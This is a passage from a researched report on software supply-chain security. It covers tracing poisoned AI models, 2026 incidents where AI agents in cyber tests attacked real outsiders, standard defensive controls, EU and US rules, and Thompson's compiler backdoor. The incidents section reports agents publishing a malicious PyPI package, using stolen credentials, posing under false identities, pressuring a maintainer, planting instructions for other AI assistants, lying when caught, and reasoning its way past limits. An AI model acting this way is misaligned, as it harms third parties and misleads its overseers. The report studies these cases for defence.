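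Without the data, an investigator can compare models. Five models from four companies invented the same 104 package names, so it is very unlikely that any one company planted them. Churilov attributes the overlap to the models learning from the same tutorials and documentation, which often refer to packages by informal names. The political bias in R1 did not appear in the Western models, so it probably came from something DeepSeek did. Such comparisons can help locate the source of a flaw, but they are weak evidence of intent. An attacker who poisoned a popular website could produce the same flaw in every company's model, and it would look like an ordinary shared mistake.

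DeepSeek could get better evidence by testing versions of R1 from before and after its political training. If the gap in code security appeared only afterwards, and that training contained no programming examples, the gap would probably be a side effect of the training. If the gap was already there, the political training could not have caused it.

A partial version of this test already exists. CrowdStrike also examined a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers, and found similar biases, often stronger ones. If the original Llama model doesn't have these biases, they must have come from R1's answers. In that case, the smaller model could have picked up the flaw from honest developers, without anyone planting it there. The same could happen to anyone who trains a model on code written by another model.

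The form of the flaw is also a clue to whether it was planted. An attacker usually wants a specific weakness that appears reliably under a condition they control, in a program that otherwise works normally. A side effect is more likely to be messy, spreading across related words and producing several kinds of bad work. R1's behaviour fits the pattern of a side effect. This evidence is not enough on its own, because an attacker who knows what investigators look for can make a planted flaw messy too.

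A model's recorded reasoning could provide evidence of intent that a human supplier seldom leaves. If R1 had written that it would weaken a program because the customer was Tibetan, that would at least show that the model was pursuing the flaw as a goal, though not whether DeepSeek had meant to teach it that goal. CrowdStrike quotes reasoning only from refusals. Reasoning that doesn't mention such a motive is weak evidence of innocence, since a model can learn a bad habit without ever mentioning it.

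All these methods start from a flaw that somebody has already found. CrowdStrike found this one because it could guess which subjects a Chinese model might treat differently. Someone who poisons training data can choose a trigger that is much harder to guess, such as the name of one company or a meaningless string of letters.

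## AI agents that attacked the software supply chain during tests

In July 2026, two organizations that test AI models discovered that agents had sent malicious code to outsiders. One agent had published a malicious package on PyPI, and another had pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept a malicious change. Both ran on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organizations may use because it is so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders, but they wrote malicious code deliberately to finish a task, whereas the flaws in the previous section were written by mistake or because somebody had steered the model.

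### A malicious package on the real PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first case. Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, an outside company, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The model had its usual safety training, but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

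The model found instructions in the files of the exercise's fictional company for new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's systems to install it. Anthropic later wrote that this was plausibly the intended solution, and it would have harmed nobody in a sealed exercise.

The model made this decision within its first 70 actions but did not publish the package until about the 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a service it needed to register. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and 15 systems ran it.

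Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so no ordinary developer seems to have installed this one. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

Anthropic learned about the package by searching its own test records, not from PyPI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. Within a day it had found the package case and two others in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

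The model's written reasoning shows that it considered whether it was on the real internet. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the issuers of the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When the security scanners began installing the package, the model assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

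### False identities and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, covers 122 runs with seven models in its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). Each agent had to get through a simulated company network and retrieve a flag. To measure the most the models could do, AISI let them download tools from the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several off-limits systems, but did not cover how agents could use the internet.

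In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places where later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's campaign.

That agent had mistaken two real software developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It hid a malicious program in what looked like an ordinary bug fix and submitted it to an open-source project. Under a second false identity, it posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. It also emailed the developers, pressing them to accept the change, and planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. When another user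 called the change malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, swapped in a different malicious program and claimed to have corrected a mistake.

The false reviewer and the pressure resemble the campaign against the maintainer of XZ Utils, though this agent made its attempt over days, without first contributing honest work. The agent also claimed that its code contained an honest bug, which is hard to believe because the program was hidden. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

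### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

AISI ran its next test in a sealed environment that also simulated the outside projects and their maintainers. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted routes presumably looked exhausted from the start.

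GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks. The model chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it, and used false identities to send harmless contributions and supportive comments until the simulated reviewer approved the code.

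These figures do not show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI designed the test using what it knew of earlier incidents and turned off filters meant to block this behaviour. Completing an attack takes skill, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it was less capable. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result.

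AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It also argued that an attack was harmless or not forbidden.

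OpenAI says in its system card, the safety document published with the model, that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI's tests included a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the same system card describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, and that the launch announcement omitted these tests. Astra may well keep to its limits more often in everyday programming than in a difficult hacking exercise.

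### The test, the task or the model

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had instructed its models to attack and told them they had no internet access, so it thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. The software developer Simon Willison took a similar view of AISI's runs, calling it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

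AISI accepts part of this. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But other agents went beyond them even with the correct instructions. Isolation would have protected the outsiders in both July cases, and AISI has since run tests with the internet off. (It is hard to get everything right. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error in one of these tests gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended.)

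The test set-up explains how the malicious code could reach real people, but not why some models sent it and others did not. On 23 October Anthropic published replays of the GitHub attack, restarting models from the same point in the original record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%.

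Anthropic had already changed its mind about the PyPI case by then. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the system seemed real after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also edited the record of the run at various points and let the model continue from there.

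| Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did next |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted against it about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A line stating outright that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
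| A reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Anthropic did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Tools for reading the model's internal state gave some hints of doubt that the model had not expressed, but Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

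AISI reached a similar conclusion in October about its own incident, which it attributes to "motivated reasoning". According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model sometimes wrongly decided that real targets were simulated but never made the opposite mistake. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in both directions. When AISI asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model would say yes and then go ahead.

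Mythos 5 mostly stopped attacking when Anthropic told it plainly that a system was real, but its attack rate did not fall when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The position of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while AISI put its warning in a summary of the work so far, and Anthropic's reminders became much less effective within three turns. The targets and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

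In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI's August report describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model had a goal beyond the exercise. None of these investigations therefore supports attributing the conduct to "misaligned aims", if that means a private plan of the model's own.

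A model can be misaligned without having a secret plan of its own. A person who deceived strangers and stole a company's credentials to complete a training exercise would have shown bad values, even if they only wanted to finish it. Anthropic now uses "misalignment" for this kind of disregard for others. The evidence fits a model that pursued its task with too little concern for outsiders, in tests where it could harm them.

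Later training seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured by a research model that stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

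### Intent when the author is an agent

If the agent counts as the supplier, these attacks came from a hostile supplier, because the agent wrote the code to harm whoever ran it and nobody altered it afterwards. An investigator can check the agent's intent in the recorded reasoning, where Mythos 5 planned a package that would steal credentials.

However, no person at Anthropic, Irregular or AISI intended to harm outsiders. If the organization running the test counts as the supplier, the case looks more like an honest mistake, in which malware meant for an exercise reached the wrong people. But a human security tester who emails malware to the wrong company is mistaken only about the address and still intends the code to do harm. The agent had the same intent, so its code was not an honest bug. It therefore seems best to class the agent as hostile and to treat the organization's error as the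 reason the agent had the chance to do harm.

The label "compromised supplier" fits less well, because no outsider had taken over an account or planted instructions. It comes closer to fitting the agents in AISI's runs that picked up another agent's accounts and instructions, because text from outside their task was influencing them.

The recorded reasoning is much less helpful for judging whether the agent meant to harm real people. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that its victims were simulated, yet it behaved in much the same way when it had strong signs that they were real. The target of an attack has even less evidence of intent. The maintainer in July had only a stranger's bug fix with a program hidden in it, and he was right to refuse it whether the stranger was a criminal or an agent that mistook him for part of an exercise.

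## What mainstream supply-chain security covers and what it misses

Each standard control checks for something that often goes along with safety, such as whether the right account published a file, but none checks directly whether code is safe to run. Organizations rely on signatures, provenance attestations, bills of materials, pinning, scanning, sandboxing, maintainers' logins, code review and, increasingly, a delay before they install anything new.

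### Checks on where code came from

A signature helps if someone swaps a file on a mirror or uploads one without the key. It did not help with XZ Utils, because the attacker, Jia Tan, signed the archives. Nor did it help with LiteLLM in October, when the company's own pipeline signed the malicious Docker images. It's hard to know how many attacks signatures have prevented, because people rarely write incident reports about files that users rejected.

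A provenance attestation is useful only to someone who knows which pipeline and source to expect, and PyPI has started to help with that. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) describes warnings that appear when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one, or when a project stops supplying attestations. The October release of LiteLLM came from a lookalike repository, so it should have set off a warning if the feature had existed. The malicious Mistral library would probably have set one off too, because its uploader bypassed the company's usual pipeline. No warning would appear if an attacker took over a Python project using its real account and workflow, as happened with keyv.

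The warnings have limited effect because they appear on the project's web page, and most people and automated systems install packages without looking at it. Some warnings will be false alarms, because projects move repositories for ordinary reasons such as a change of company name. Many older releases have no attestations, but as PyPI's Nicole Harris points out, that does not make them malicious.

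Maintainer authentication is meant to ensure that the person publishing a release owns the account. GitHub, which runs npm, is restricting the tokens that let developers skip the second login check. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), from about January 2027 these tokens will only be able to submit a release, which a person must approve with a second login check before it is published. This should hinder the Mini Shai-Hulud worm on developers' computers, but not in build pipelines, where the worm uses identity tokens instead.

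A hostile supplier passes these login checks because the account is his own. Registries can only make it a little harder for him to get an account. In October, PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) announced that PyPI now rejects disposable email addresses. This may inconvenience someone who needs dozens of throwaway accounts, but it would hardly hinder someone prepared to spend two years on one identity.

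### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is most useful after somebody else has discovered a problem. A company that learns that LiteLLM 1.82.8 is malicious can search its lists for that version, including where it is a transitive dependency. This works for all three classes, but the list doesn't show that a component is dangerous, and would have recorded postmark-mcp 1.0.16 like any other. There is little direct evidence of how much time such lists have saved in real incidents.

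Bills of materials for AI list models and datasets as well as software components, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for them. If such a list had named the models used in training, users of DeepSeek's smaller Llama-based model could have seen that it was trained on R1's answers and so might share R1's faults. They could not have learned from the list what those faults were, and they would have had to rely on the developer to be honest about the training data.

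Agents make dependency lists harder to keep up to date, because they choose libraries while they work and many skills name their dependencies only in written instructions. An organization would have to record what its agents install as they install it. Even then, a function that one agent sends another in a message has no package name or version number to put on the list.

### Two kinds of scanning

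Vulnerability scanners compare components with the public catalogue of known flaws. They are one of the few controls aimed mainly at honest bugs, but they detect only bugs that somebody has already reported. The fault in XLA, for example, was not in any catalogue. Scanners also flag many flaws that don't matter in practice. On ClawHub, input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

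The scanner is also a dependency, and it often has access to valuable credentials. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* traces the attack on the Trivy scanner to a token that TeamPCP had stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured job on GitHub. As at TanStack, the job gave outsiders' contributions too much access.

Malware scanners look for code that resembles known malware or behaves like it, and some now detect attacks very quickly. StepSecurity says its tools detected April's attack on packages from the software company SAP within minutes of the first malicious release. StepSecurity sells those tools, but the discovery times in the TanStack and Tensorlake attacks make the claim believable.

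These were also easy for a scanner to detect. All four SAP packages carried the same 11.6-megabyte credential stealer, hidden in scrambled code and started during installation. A date function that omits 29 February contains nothing comparable for a scanner to find, whether the omission was malicious or an honest mistake. Scanners that rely on fixed rules also miss most of the harmful skills on ClawHub, which give their instructions in ordinary English.

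### Code review

A reviewer can object to a flawed change before anyone installs it, whatever caused the flaw. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's disguised bug fix in July did not need to know that an AI agent had written it. Review also hindered the October attacker at LiteLLM, who had to disable the review requirement with a stolen token.

Code review is weakest against the people who run it. Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in xz Utils, reviewed other people's work and could merge his own. A project with one maintainer has no second person to review changes. Reviewers also overlook honest mistakes. Missing lines are especially hard to notice because the reviewer has to think of a case that the author left out.

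### Pinning, and what counts as a version

Pinning kept the malicious March versions out of LiteLLM's Docker image, and anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept a clean copy. Pinning also keeps old honest bugs in place, as it did in the ClawHub skills whose authors had pinned outdated packages.

Pinning a dependency to a file hash is safer than pinning it to a version label. A hash identifies the exact file contents, but anyone who controls a GitHub project can move a version label to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's labels. Help Net Security's *PyPI hardens package security with new upload restrictions* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises to a movable reference of this kind, although the exact route into LiteLLM remains uncertain.

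A Python release can consist of several files for different systems. Until July, maintainers could also add files to a PyPI release years later without changing its version number. Someone with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to a version that users had long trusted. PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attack that used this gap, and suggests that attackers had not noticed it.

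PyPI had delayed the change because some projects add files to existing releases when a new version of Python comes out. It found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the original release. The new rule therefore seems to cause legitimate projects very little trouble.

### A seven-day wait

Delaying an update gives other people time to find problems in it first. Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency upgrades, has waited three days by default before suggesting a new release. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says that security updates are exempt. The delay applies only to Dependabot's proposals, so a developer can still install the newest version directly. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, points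 out that recent versions of pip, Python's package installer, have a separate setting to prevent that.

Suppose a company waits seven days before installing any release. The table applies this rule to several cases.

| Release | Time until discovery, removal or public warning | Effect of a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | About 11 minutes | Avoided |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 30 minutes at most | Avoided |
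| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About two and a half hours | Avoided |
| elementary-data, 2026 | About 12 hours | Avoided |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | 8 days | Installed one day before the warning |
| XZ Utils, February 2024 | 34 days | Installed almost four weeks before the warning |
| Log4j, a Java logging library with an honest bug | Over eight years | No practical difference |

The Python package elementary-data had more than a million downloads a month. Attackers stole the project's credentials by exploiting a flaw in one of its GitHub jobs, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*.

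A three-day wait would have given the same result in every row, so these cases don't support waiting the extra four days. All the releases the wait would have avoided came from compromised suppliers and contained conspicuous malware. The ones it would have let through came from patient or inconspicuous attackers and from an author who made a mistake.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a delay before installing new releases could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious ones. That is probably true of known attacks. But any such review necessarily omits undiscovered attacks, so it will overstate how quickly malicious releases are discovered.

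Delaying the installation of new releases works best while some people or automated systems still install or inspect them right away. Security companies' scanners would inspect new packages even if everyone waited, and they seem to have caught the TanStack and Tensorlake releases. But in March, PyPI heard about the malicious LiteLLM version from an engineer whose laptop had installed it within minutes of its release. If he had waited a week, its discovery would have depended on scanners and on other people who had not waited.

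Waiting to install updates can help with honest bugs that are frequent and obvious. Anyone who received the CrowdStrike update a day late would have heard about the crashes first. The same delay is harmful when the new release fixes a flaw. Attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable copies of Log4j within hours after the bug became public in December 2021. Anyone who waited seven days to install the fix would have been exposed all that time.

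In an invented example, a company installs 5,000 releases a year, one of which is malicious and would be caught within a week. Another 50 repair security flaws, and an attacker would exploit one in 25 of those flaws against the company if the repairs were delayed by a week. Delaying every release by a week prevents one attack and allows two. If the company instead installs the 45 publicly announced repairs immediately and delays everything else, including the 5 unannounced repairs, it still prevents the one malicious release and allows an average of only 0.2 attacks a year. In this example, exempting announced repairs matters more than the exact length of the wait.

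Debian's stable releases follow a similar policy on a much longer timescale. They keep most packages at the same version for years and add security fixes separately, which is largely why the XZ backdoor mainly reached test systems. The policy works because people at Debian prepare those fixes, and a small company using ClawHub skills has no equivalent team.

Under the 14-day rule, an attacker can still add a file to a PyPI release on its eighth day, after a seven-day wait has ended. A tool that counts the wait from each file's upload time, rather than from the day the version first appeared, would exclude the late file.

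### Turning off install scripts

In many of the npm attacks, the malicious code ran as soon as someone installed the package, before any program used it. Version 12 of the npm program, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the user approves them. By default, it also blocks dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses outside the registry. When it skips a script, the installation normally continues with a warning, though a company can make it fail instead.

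Some legitimate packages need these scripts, for example to compile C or C++ code. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm blocks such a build even if the package does not list an install script. Paul McCarty, a vulnerability researcher, expects many developers to approve whatever is blocking their work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, he also warns that honest maintainers may adopt odd workarounds that look like malware, which would make scanning harder. Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, supports the change but expects attackers to move to companies' private registries.

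Later attacks suggest that old versions of npm will matter for some time. The worm that spread from keyv on 4 August, about four weeks after npm 12 came out, relied on install scripts, according to SC Media. Endor Labs (2026) had verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages by that morning, Pacific time. SC Media reported far more affected packages, over 1,280, but Endor Labs called its count a minimum. On either count, many machines were still running install scripts.

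Attackers can also do without install scripts. Microsoft (2026) describes a 14 July attack on packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Five malicious versions appeared within about ninety minutes, and their code ran when a program loaded the package. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped this attack, or the malicious version of LiteLLM whose code ran when a program loaded the proxy server.

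### Sandboxing and the Tensorlake release

A sandbox can reduce the damage from any of the three classes even if no one has found the flaw, but it only blocks actions the code doesn't need to do its job. An email tool has to send email, so a sandbox that allowed postmark-mcp to connect only to Postmark's service would have let every stolen copy through. A sandbox also wouldn't have corrected the wrong words that the XLA bug produced.

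The attack on Tensorlake in October 2026 exposed another limitation. Tensorlake is a cloud platform where developers run AI agents and AI-generated code in isolated environments. Developers who use it from JavaScript or the related language TypeScript install its client package from npm. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week.

According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone added malicious files to Tensorlake's main branch under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. A day later, the project's own release workflow published them in version 0.5.144 of the package, which carried a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm. Socket published *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) before 03:00 UTC on 8 October.

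Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) puts detection at about 11 minutes after publication. At the package's average rate, there would have been only about 13 downloads by then. At LiteLLM's rate, there would have been about 18,700 installations. But the malicious files had already been in the public source for about a day, and a required second review there might have stopped them before anyone could install the package.

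The worm ran outside Tensorlake's isolated environments, when a developer installed the client package on a laptop, server or build machine, even if the developer never started an agent. Those machines often hold the cloud credentials and publishing tokens that the isolation is supposed to keep away from untrusted code. To contain this kind of attack, an organization has to isolate installation too, on a machine without valuable credentials. The new npm default would also have blocked the worm's install script, unless the developer had already approved scripts from Tensorlake.

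Revoking stolen credentials immediately, the usual response, could do further damage here, because the malware checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and could delete the victim's home folder if the victim had revoked it. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to isolate the machine and remove the program that monitors the token before revoking it. In the TanStack attack, a similar program checked the token every minute and shut itself down after 24 hours, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

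### The controls against the three classes

| Control | What it checks | Hostile supplier | Compromised supplier | Honest bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Whether the key's holder approved this file | No help: Jia Tan signed XZ | Helps if the attacker lacks the key; LiteLLM's pipeline signed the October images | No help: XLA was genuine |
| Provenance | Which pipeline and source produced the file | No help: the true record leads to the attacker | Would have exposed LiteLLM in October, but not keyv | No help: XLA came from its real supplier |
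| Bill of materials | Which components are present | Finds copies after a warning: postmark-mcp | Finds copies after a warning: LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Finds copies after a warning: Log4j |
| Vulnerability scanning | Whether a component has a publicly known flaw | Found nothing in postmark-mcp | Little help; Trivy was probably the way into LiteLLM | Finds known flaws, many out of reach: ClawHub |
| Malware scanning | Whether code resembles malware | Catches crude attacks: some ClawHub skills | Often quick: TanStack, Tensorlake | No help: the leap-day function |
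| Pinning | Whether this is the file used before | Keeps out later versions: postmark-mcp | Protected LiteLLM's Docker image in March | Preserves old flaws: ClawHub |
| Delayed updates | Whether a release has been public for long enough | Too short for XZ and postmark-mcp | Avoids most quick attacks: TanStack, LiteLLM | Avoids obvious faults: CrowdStrike; delays repairs: Log4j |
| Maintainer authentication | Whether the account's owner is publishing | No help: Jia Tan used his own account | Stops some thefts, but not LiteLLM's stolen tokens | No help |
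| Code review | Whether another person accepts the change | Stopped Mythos 5's bug fix, but not Jia Tan | Delayed LiteLLM's October attacker | Finds some, but easily misses a leap day |
| Sandboxing | What running code can reach | Limits damage, but postmark-mcp had to send email | Limits damage, but Tensorlake's installer ran outside | Limits damage, but not wrong answers: XLA |

A defender who adopts all ten does not get ten independent chances to stop an attack, because whoever controls a project's release pipeline may be able to produce a valid signature, a valid attestation and an authenticated upload together.

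### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour report. These include incidents that could put malicious code into a product, so manufacturers would have to report an attack like October's on LiteLLM if the product was within the Act's scope.

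These duties would not have covered the XLA bug, because nobody was exploiting it and the Act generally doesn't cover services that run only on their provider's servers. In products the Act does cover, an honest bug must be reported once an attacker exploits it.

Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them regularly, repair flaws without delay and keep a bill of materials that lists at least the direct dependencies. They will also have to take due care when choosing third-party components. These duties apply whether or not anyone intended the flaw, so they cover honest bugs that an attacker could exploit, but the Act's definition of a vulnerability excludes faults that only make an AI system's answers worse.

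Volunteers who publish open-source software without making a business of it have no duties as manufacturers under the Act. Lasse Collin would not have become liable for XZ Utils. A company selling a product that contained it would have to check the component and tell him about any vulnerability it found. The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organizations such as foundations that give sustained support to projects meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and have some reporting duties, but authorities can't fine them for breaking the Act.

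A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person who suffers injury or certain other losses because of a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. This may give companies a stronger reason to test for some honest bugs than the security rules do.

### Guidance from NIST, CISA, OWASP and OpenSSF

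In the United States, the main reference is the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends ways to protect, review and test code, and to respond to vulnerabilities, including looking for the root cause so that the same mistake does not recur. It therefore covers honest bugs as well as attacks. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI extends the framework to models and training data, and recommends checking the data for signs of poisoning.

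The framework is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. The US government used to require its software suppliers to attest that they followed parts of it, but the White House budget office withdrew that general requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to individual agencies.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft list of minimum contents for software bills of materials in August 2025, which adds items such as a hash for each component. It also joined other agencies that year in recommending signatures and provenance records for AI training data. These measures help an organization identify what it uses, but they do not show whether an authentic component works correctly.

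OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes supply-chain weaknesses in its 2025 list for language-model applications and in a later list for agents. The agent list covers components that an agent loads while it works, which older guidance mostly leaves out. The lists also cover some honest bugs, such as unsafe handling of a model's output, but they are only advice.

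The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports a format for signing AI models, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as signing other files. It has also published a guide to writing instructions for AI coding assistants, with advice on checking inputs and choosing dependencies. The guide is aimed at honest bugs, but the evidence for relying on instructions is weak, since telling agents to write secure code helped only a little in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

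## Checks that do not rely on trusting the supplier

A compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code contains no trace of one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how this works.

Ken Thompson described a two-step attack on the Unix C compiler. First, the attacker adds code to the compiler that recognizes the login program's source and makes the compiled program accept a password the attacker knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this code, so the attacker then adds more code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both additions when compiling it. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both additions from the source. From then on, whenever someone uses the installed compiler to compile the clean source, the resulting compiler contains both additions.

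*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried his compiler attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. Two Air Force evaluators, Karger and Schell, had described the same danger ten years before Thompson's lecture.

Rebuilding a program from its source and comparing the results can expose many attacks on build pipelines, but not a backdoor that the compiler inserts. The rebuilt program has the same backdoor because the same compiler built it. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone can write all the code they use, and a company whose agents install new packages every day certainly cannot.

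### Compiling the compiler twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a check from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The check needs a second compiler, which can be slow and poor in most other ways. The simplest case involves a compiler A, its supposed source code, and an unrelated compiler T.

1. Use A to compile its own source. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, something in the process varies between runs, and the tester has to fix that before going on. A backdoored compiler can pass this check too.
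2. Use T to compile A's source. This produces a new compiler, B1. Its machine code will look quite different from A's, because T made it, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
3. Use B1 to compile A's source again, which produces B2.
4. Compare B2 with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, A and B1 behave in the same way, even though their machine code differs. Wheeler gives the example of a program that calculates 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different machine code, but both versions print 4. Given the same source, A and B1 must therefore produce the same output, so B2 is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, A and B2 will differ, because the backdoor was not in the source and A was not used to make B2.

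The method assumes that T implements the programming language the way A's source requires, that the compiler is deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), and that the tester can reliably obtain and compare the files. T can contain malware, as long as none of it affects these particular compilations. To make such malware less likely, Wheeler suggests using a T that is much older than A or that runs on a different kind of processor.

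Someone who has a trustworthy compiler, T, might still use A because T may be too slow or limited for everyday work. Wheeler points out that if everybody built their software with T, attackers would target T instead. When T serves only as a check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. An attacker can get around the method by putting malicious code into the public source of one version and removing it from the next. The later compiler can then be malicious even though its own source is clean. He calls this a "pop-up" attack and advises repeating the test for every release.

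### Reproducible builds

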